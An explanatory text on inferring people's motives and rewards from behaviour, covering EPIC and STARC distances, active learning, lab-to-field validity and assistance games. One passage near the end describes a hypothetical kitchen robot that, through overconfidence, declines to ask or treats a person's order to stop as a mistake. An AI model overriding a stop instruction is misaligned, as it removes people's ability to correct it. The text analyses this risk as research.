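Changing the circumstances can help distinguish motives that produce the same behaviour in a fixed kitchen. Suppose Alice regularly leaves onions for Bob. The table shows what each explanation predicts if no other explanation applies.

| Why she passes the onion | Passing costs her more | Nobody watches | The onion no longer helps him | Her partner is new |
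|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Passes less, and stops when the cost exceeds λ times his gain | No change | Stops | Continues if she cares about people in general |
| Reputation | Passes less, unless a costly gift looks better | Stops | Continues if onlookers can't tell | Continues if somebody is watching |
| Reciprocity | Passes less, and stops when the cost exceeds the value of the favour | Continues if he will know who helped | Stops | Continues only if they may meet again |
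| A rule | Little change | Continues if she accepts the rule, stops if she only fears a penalty | Continues, unless the rule makes an exception | Continues if the rule covers everyone |
| Error | Happens less often, if she notices the cost | No change | No change | No change |

How much Alice gives up by helping is the easiest thing to vary, but it is probably the least useful test by itself, because it affects her behaviour in the same direction whether she is motivated by concern, reputation or reciprocity. Testing whether she stops passing onions when the recipient's pot is full separates concern from error and from most rules, but not from reciprocity, since a useless onion earns no favour. Combining tests gives the best evidence. If Alice passes onions to a stranger she will never meet again, with nobody watching, and stops when the stranger's pot is full, then reputation, reciprocity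 and error are all poor explanations.

Even then, she may be following a rule such as "leave an onion for anybody who has run out", which produces the same behaviour as concern when helping is easy. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to make helping much harder for her, or find a need that the rule doesn't mention.

An observer also cannot easily learn how people behave when nobody is watching, because the observer is watching. Qi and colleagues published a list of donations that identified each donor only by the last five characters of an account number, to discourage people from giving for appearances. Their participants still knew that the researchers would see the amounts. Alice may likewise behave well because she knows a camera is recording her.

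Most people have several of these motives at once, so the observer should measure how much less often Alice passes, not just whether she stops. If she passes 80 per cent of the time in company and 50 per cent when she believes she is alone, reputation accounts for some of her help but not all of it.

### Choosing the next situation

An observer with some control over what it sees can look for situations where its remaining hypotheses predict different behaviour. Active IRL chooses the situations in which to request a demonstration, while environment design changes the environment, for instance by moving a counter.

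The calculation is simple for one choice. Suppose the observer thinks Alice's λ is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1, and takes her consistency parameter β to be 1. A gift costs her $5, and the observer can choose how much Bob receives. Learning for certain which λ is correct would provide one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

| Bob receives | Gives if λ is 0.6 | Gives if λ is 1 | Expected information |
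|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 12% | 50% | 0.13 bits |
| $7 | 31% | 88% | 0.26 bits |
| $10 | 73% | 99% | 0.13 bits |
| $20 | over 99% | over 99% | under 0.001 bits |

One choice at $7 gives about as much evidence of how much Alice cares as two choices at $10 or hundreds at $20. She will almost certainly be generous at $20, so her generosity there would be very weak evidence.

Results described earlier give both approaches theoretical support. Amin and Singh showed that an observer who chooses the environments needs fairly few, and Bergerault and colleagues showed that varying a policy can reveal what a fixed routine hides. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave the choice of informative groups to future work, and the algorithms in their tests could not choose their groups.

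All of this is harder with third parties, because an observer can't easily reassign the cooks, and creating a shortage to see who helps would harm somebody. But the observer can prioritize recordings of shifts when onions ran short or a new cook arrived.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Two reward functions can look completely different and recommend the same behaviour, so subtracting one from the other tells us little. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any potential shaping. For a step from situation s to situation s′ by action a, it replaces the reward with

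R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward from s′) − (average reward from s) − a constant

where the averages are over a chosen spread of actions and next situations. If somebody has added a bonus for being in s′, the reward for entering s′ is higher and the average reward for leaving it is lower by the matching amount, so the bonus cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps and reports

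distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

When each choice ends at once, we can calculate the distance between two values of λ. If the gains and losses to Alice and to Bob are equally large across the chosen situations and unrelated to each other, the distance is the sine of half the difference between the two values' angles on the scale of social value orientation. A λ of 1 is then 0.38 from a λ of 0 and 0.12 from a λ of 0.6. If instead whatever is good for Alice is always equally good for Bob, all values of λ above −1 are at distance zero from each other, because no choice puts Alice's and Bob's interests in conflict.

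In the maze, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted failure well. Measured over a mixture of expert and random movement, the two adversarial rewards were 0.40 and 0.89 from the true one. Rewards learned from comparisons or direct labels were within 0.06 of it, and policies trained on them did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. That was also true in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The methods weren't tested on equal terms, since comparisons and labels can cover places that an expert's demonstrations never reach.

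The choice of steps matters as much as it did for λ. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that matches the true one except near a remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005 over the expert's steps, no more than the true reward's estimated distance from itself, but 0.40 over the mixture. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes the opposite problem. EPIC can rely on a learned reward's values for steps outside its training data, where they may be inaccurate.

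STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) takes account of how the environment works. It removes potential shaping and any shifting of reward between the possible results of one action, then rescales both rewards and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small. This loss is the most that the true reward could fall when a machine switches to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, STARC's correlation with the actual loss from following the wrong reward was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

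The guarantee applies to one environment at a time. In the earlier wet-counter example, the STARC distance between the helpful cook's reward and the mess-loving cook's is zero, but on a dry counter it is large. Skalse and colleagues advise using the transition probabilities of the environment where the machine will work, which requires knowing those probabilities.

Estimates of the distance can also be poor. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was about 0.90, although the true distance was zero. The shaped version was still estimated to be closer to the original than a reward with a second target, a random reward or the exact opposite of the original.

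Both measures compare an inferred reward with the true one, and no one knows Alice's true reward. Researchers can instead compare the rewards inferred by two methods, or from two halves of her record. A large distance between the two estimates would be a warning, but a small one would not show that either is right, since both could contain the same mistake.

### Other assumptions about mistakes

Alice's three gifts and one refusal give an estimated λ of 0.61 if β is 1, and 0.72 if β is 0.5. With β at 1, the estimate rises to 0.77 if she overlooks Bob's need one time in five. If she sometimes gives without thinking, the estimate depends on how often she does so, and it falls to 0.50 if she does so on half of all occasions.

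So the observer might reasonably report a range of 0.5 to 0.8, but not a precise figure such as 0.61. Even the range depends on which models it tried. A λ of 0 fits almost perfectly under a model in which she gives without thinking on three occasions out of four. Skalse and Abate accept that no behaviour model will be completely right, and ask how much error an inference can tolerate. They cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which a wrong assumption about a person's options sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

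### From the laboratory to the street

An independent measure of concern would help, but economic games, the obvious candidate, predict behaviour elsewhere rather badly. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) had the same people play several games, observed their social behaviour outside the laboratory and asked about their past conduct. The games explained both poorly. The paper's review of earlier studies found that 39.7 per cent of the correlations between games and field behaviour were statistically significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation between people.

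The Lambda Slider's correlation of about 0.45 with real donations is much better, but the donation was also a division of money on a screen, made a few minutes later. This tests whether hypothetical choices predict similar real ones, not whether they predict that someone would visit a sick colleague.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, tried to make the dictator game more like real giving. Across versions of the game, they added a recipient in real need, money the player had earned, and a face-to-face request. Students played a version of the game and returned a few days later for unrelated tasks, after which they received €15 in small notes and coins. As they left, they crossed a square where a woman with a collection bucket asked them to give to a charity. Some weeks later they got an email about volunteering.

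The game's correlation with giving in the square rose dramatically as the game came to resemble that giving, but its correlation with interest in volunteering did not. A test can therefore predict one kind of help well and another poorly, even when both benefit charities.

The better prediction is not necessarily better evidence of concern. Asking face to face in the laboratory creates the same pressure to say yes as asking in the square, and DellaVigna and colleagues' experiment with flyers suggested that such pressure accounts for many gifts. If this pressure affects behaviour in both the game and the square, it raises the correlation between them without making either a purer measure of λ.

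Researchers also need to agree on what a game should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 named some real setting to which their games should relate, ranging from household bargaining and charity to taxation and military action. Without an agreed target, researchers can dismiss a failed prediction as irrelevant and explain a successful one afterwards. For the same reason, the designers of a kitchen robot should write down, before they look at the results, which behaviour an estimate of λ ought to predict.

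The way a task is described can also affect how people behave. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Lee Cronk found that framing changed how Maasai men played this game, and Oliveira and colleagues give this as one reason for training on many contexts. Two observers could therefore watch the same men play for the same stakes and infer different values of λ, if one saw the plain version and the other saw the framed one.

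The remaining source of evidence is the people themselves. Alice is unlikely to give an unflattering answer if asked "Do you care about Bob?", but she can correct the observer on facts, such as by saying that she didn't know the counter was shared or that Bob had told her to stop. Bob can say whether the onions were any use. If Alice rejects the observer's explanation of her motives, the observer shouldn't automatically prefer either account. It should look for a situation in which the two predict different behaviour.

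### Acting while still unsure

A machine may have to act before anyone has run most of these tests. It can keep several hypotheses, with a probability for each, and look for an action that is acceptable under all of them. For example, Alice may pass onions out of concern, out of habit or to please the manager. Keeping the counter clear is sensible in all three cases, but choosing her to look after a sick colleague is sensible only if she acts out of concern.

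This caution has a limit because, with enough hypotheses, every action does harm under at least one of them, and doing nothing can do harm too. The machine then has to ask or weigh how probable each hypothesis is.

Suppose a kitchen robot sees smoke over Bob's pan. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that his sauce is burning, in which case moving the pan is worth 10 to him. Otherwise he is charring something on purpose, and moving it costs him 20. Moving the pan at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, which is better than leaving it alone. Asking first costs 1 for the interruption, but if Bob answers correctly it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. In general, asking is better than acting at once when

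(chance of harm) × (size of the harm) > cost of asking

so here the robot should ask unless the chance of harm is below 5 per cent. If asking is impossible, it can defer by leaving the decision to Bob, which is reasonable when he is likely to notice in time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds this uncertainty into the problem. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Researchers now often call these set-ups assistance games. Learning the reward helps the robot earn more, so it has a reason to watch and ask, and the person has a reason to teach. The best pair of policies needs to depend only on the present situation and the robot's current beliefs about the reward.

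The most serious objection is that the robot defers only as long as it believes it might be wrong. If its hypotheses leave out the possibility that Bob is charring peppers, it puts the chance of harm at zero and never asks. Even if he shouts at it to stop, it may treat the shout as a mistake. A robot that calculates correctly can still decide not to ask. Suppose it thinks Bob gives the wrong answer three times in ten. Asking and following his answer is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 3.4, less than the 4 it expects from moving the pan at once.

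A defender can reply that a good assistant should behave this way, since nobody wants a helper who asks about every pan. That is fair if the robot's confidence matches its accuracy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument gives some reason to doubt that it will. The robot can't learn from behaviour alone which actions are mistakes, and a wrong assumption about them may make it more confident as data accumulates. It seems wise for its designers to add a rule that it must stop whenever told to, but that rule wouldn't follow from the game itself.

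Assistance games also assume that the person will help the robot learn what they want. Milli and Dragan's results, described in the first section, suggest that a robot shouldn't count on people to teach well. Exact solutions take a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. The basic game also includes only one person, whereas a kitchen has at least two.

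### Copying people and serving them

With two people, it matters a great deal which part of the inferred preferences a machine acts on. Skalse and Abate point out that a machine meant to understand what people want needs to find their true motives, while one meant only to imitate them just needs an inferred reward that helps it do so. A robot that copies Alice's λ of 0.6 will help Bob about as much as she would. But a robot that serves both cooks needs to know what each of them wants for themselves, and Alice's λ doesn't determine how much Bob's wants should count.

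Adding up everybody's total rewards doesn't solve this. Suppose Alice dislikes Bob and has a λ of −0.5 towards him, while he is fond of her and has a λ of 1. Her total reward is her own minus half of his, and his total is his own plus hers. The sum counts her reward twice and his only half, so the robot would give Alice's reward four times as much weight as Bob's.

If the robot adds up their own rewards instead, each counts once, which is why Villin and Dimitrakakis's separation of own rewards from altruism is useful. But somebody must still decide how to compare Alice's units of reward with Bob's. If the observer assumes the same β for both, the cook who chooses more consistently will seem to want everything more strongly, and the robot will favour that cook.

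Observed values can also include prejudice. Suppose the cooks in a restaurant pass onions freely to one another but rarely to colleagues from a particular country. A system that learns accurately from these cooks will infer a lower λ towards those colleagues, and a robot that acts on it will also give them fewer onions. More data would make the robot reproduce the prejudice more accurately. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this danger, noting that children pick up racial biases by watching adults and that AI systems have learned bias from their training data.

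Oliveira and colleagues suggest filtering both what the system learns from and what it does. A filter needs a standard for what counts as discrimination, and that standard can't simply be the behaviour of the group being watched. They mention the law and the principles of the wider society as possible sources. They also warn that somebody could use a system that has learned a group's manners to win people's trust and exploit it.

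Serving people's own rewards removes only part of this problem. If nobody has left Dan an onion for months, he may have stopped checking the counter. An observer who never sees him go there may infer that he doesn't want onions. The robot would then neglect him, although it could check the inference by leaving a few onions out for him or asking him.
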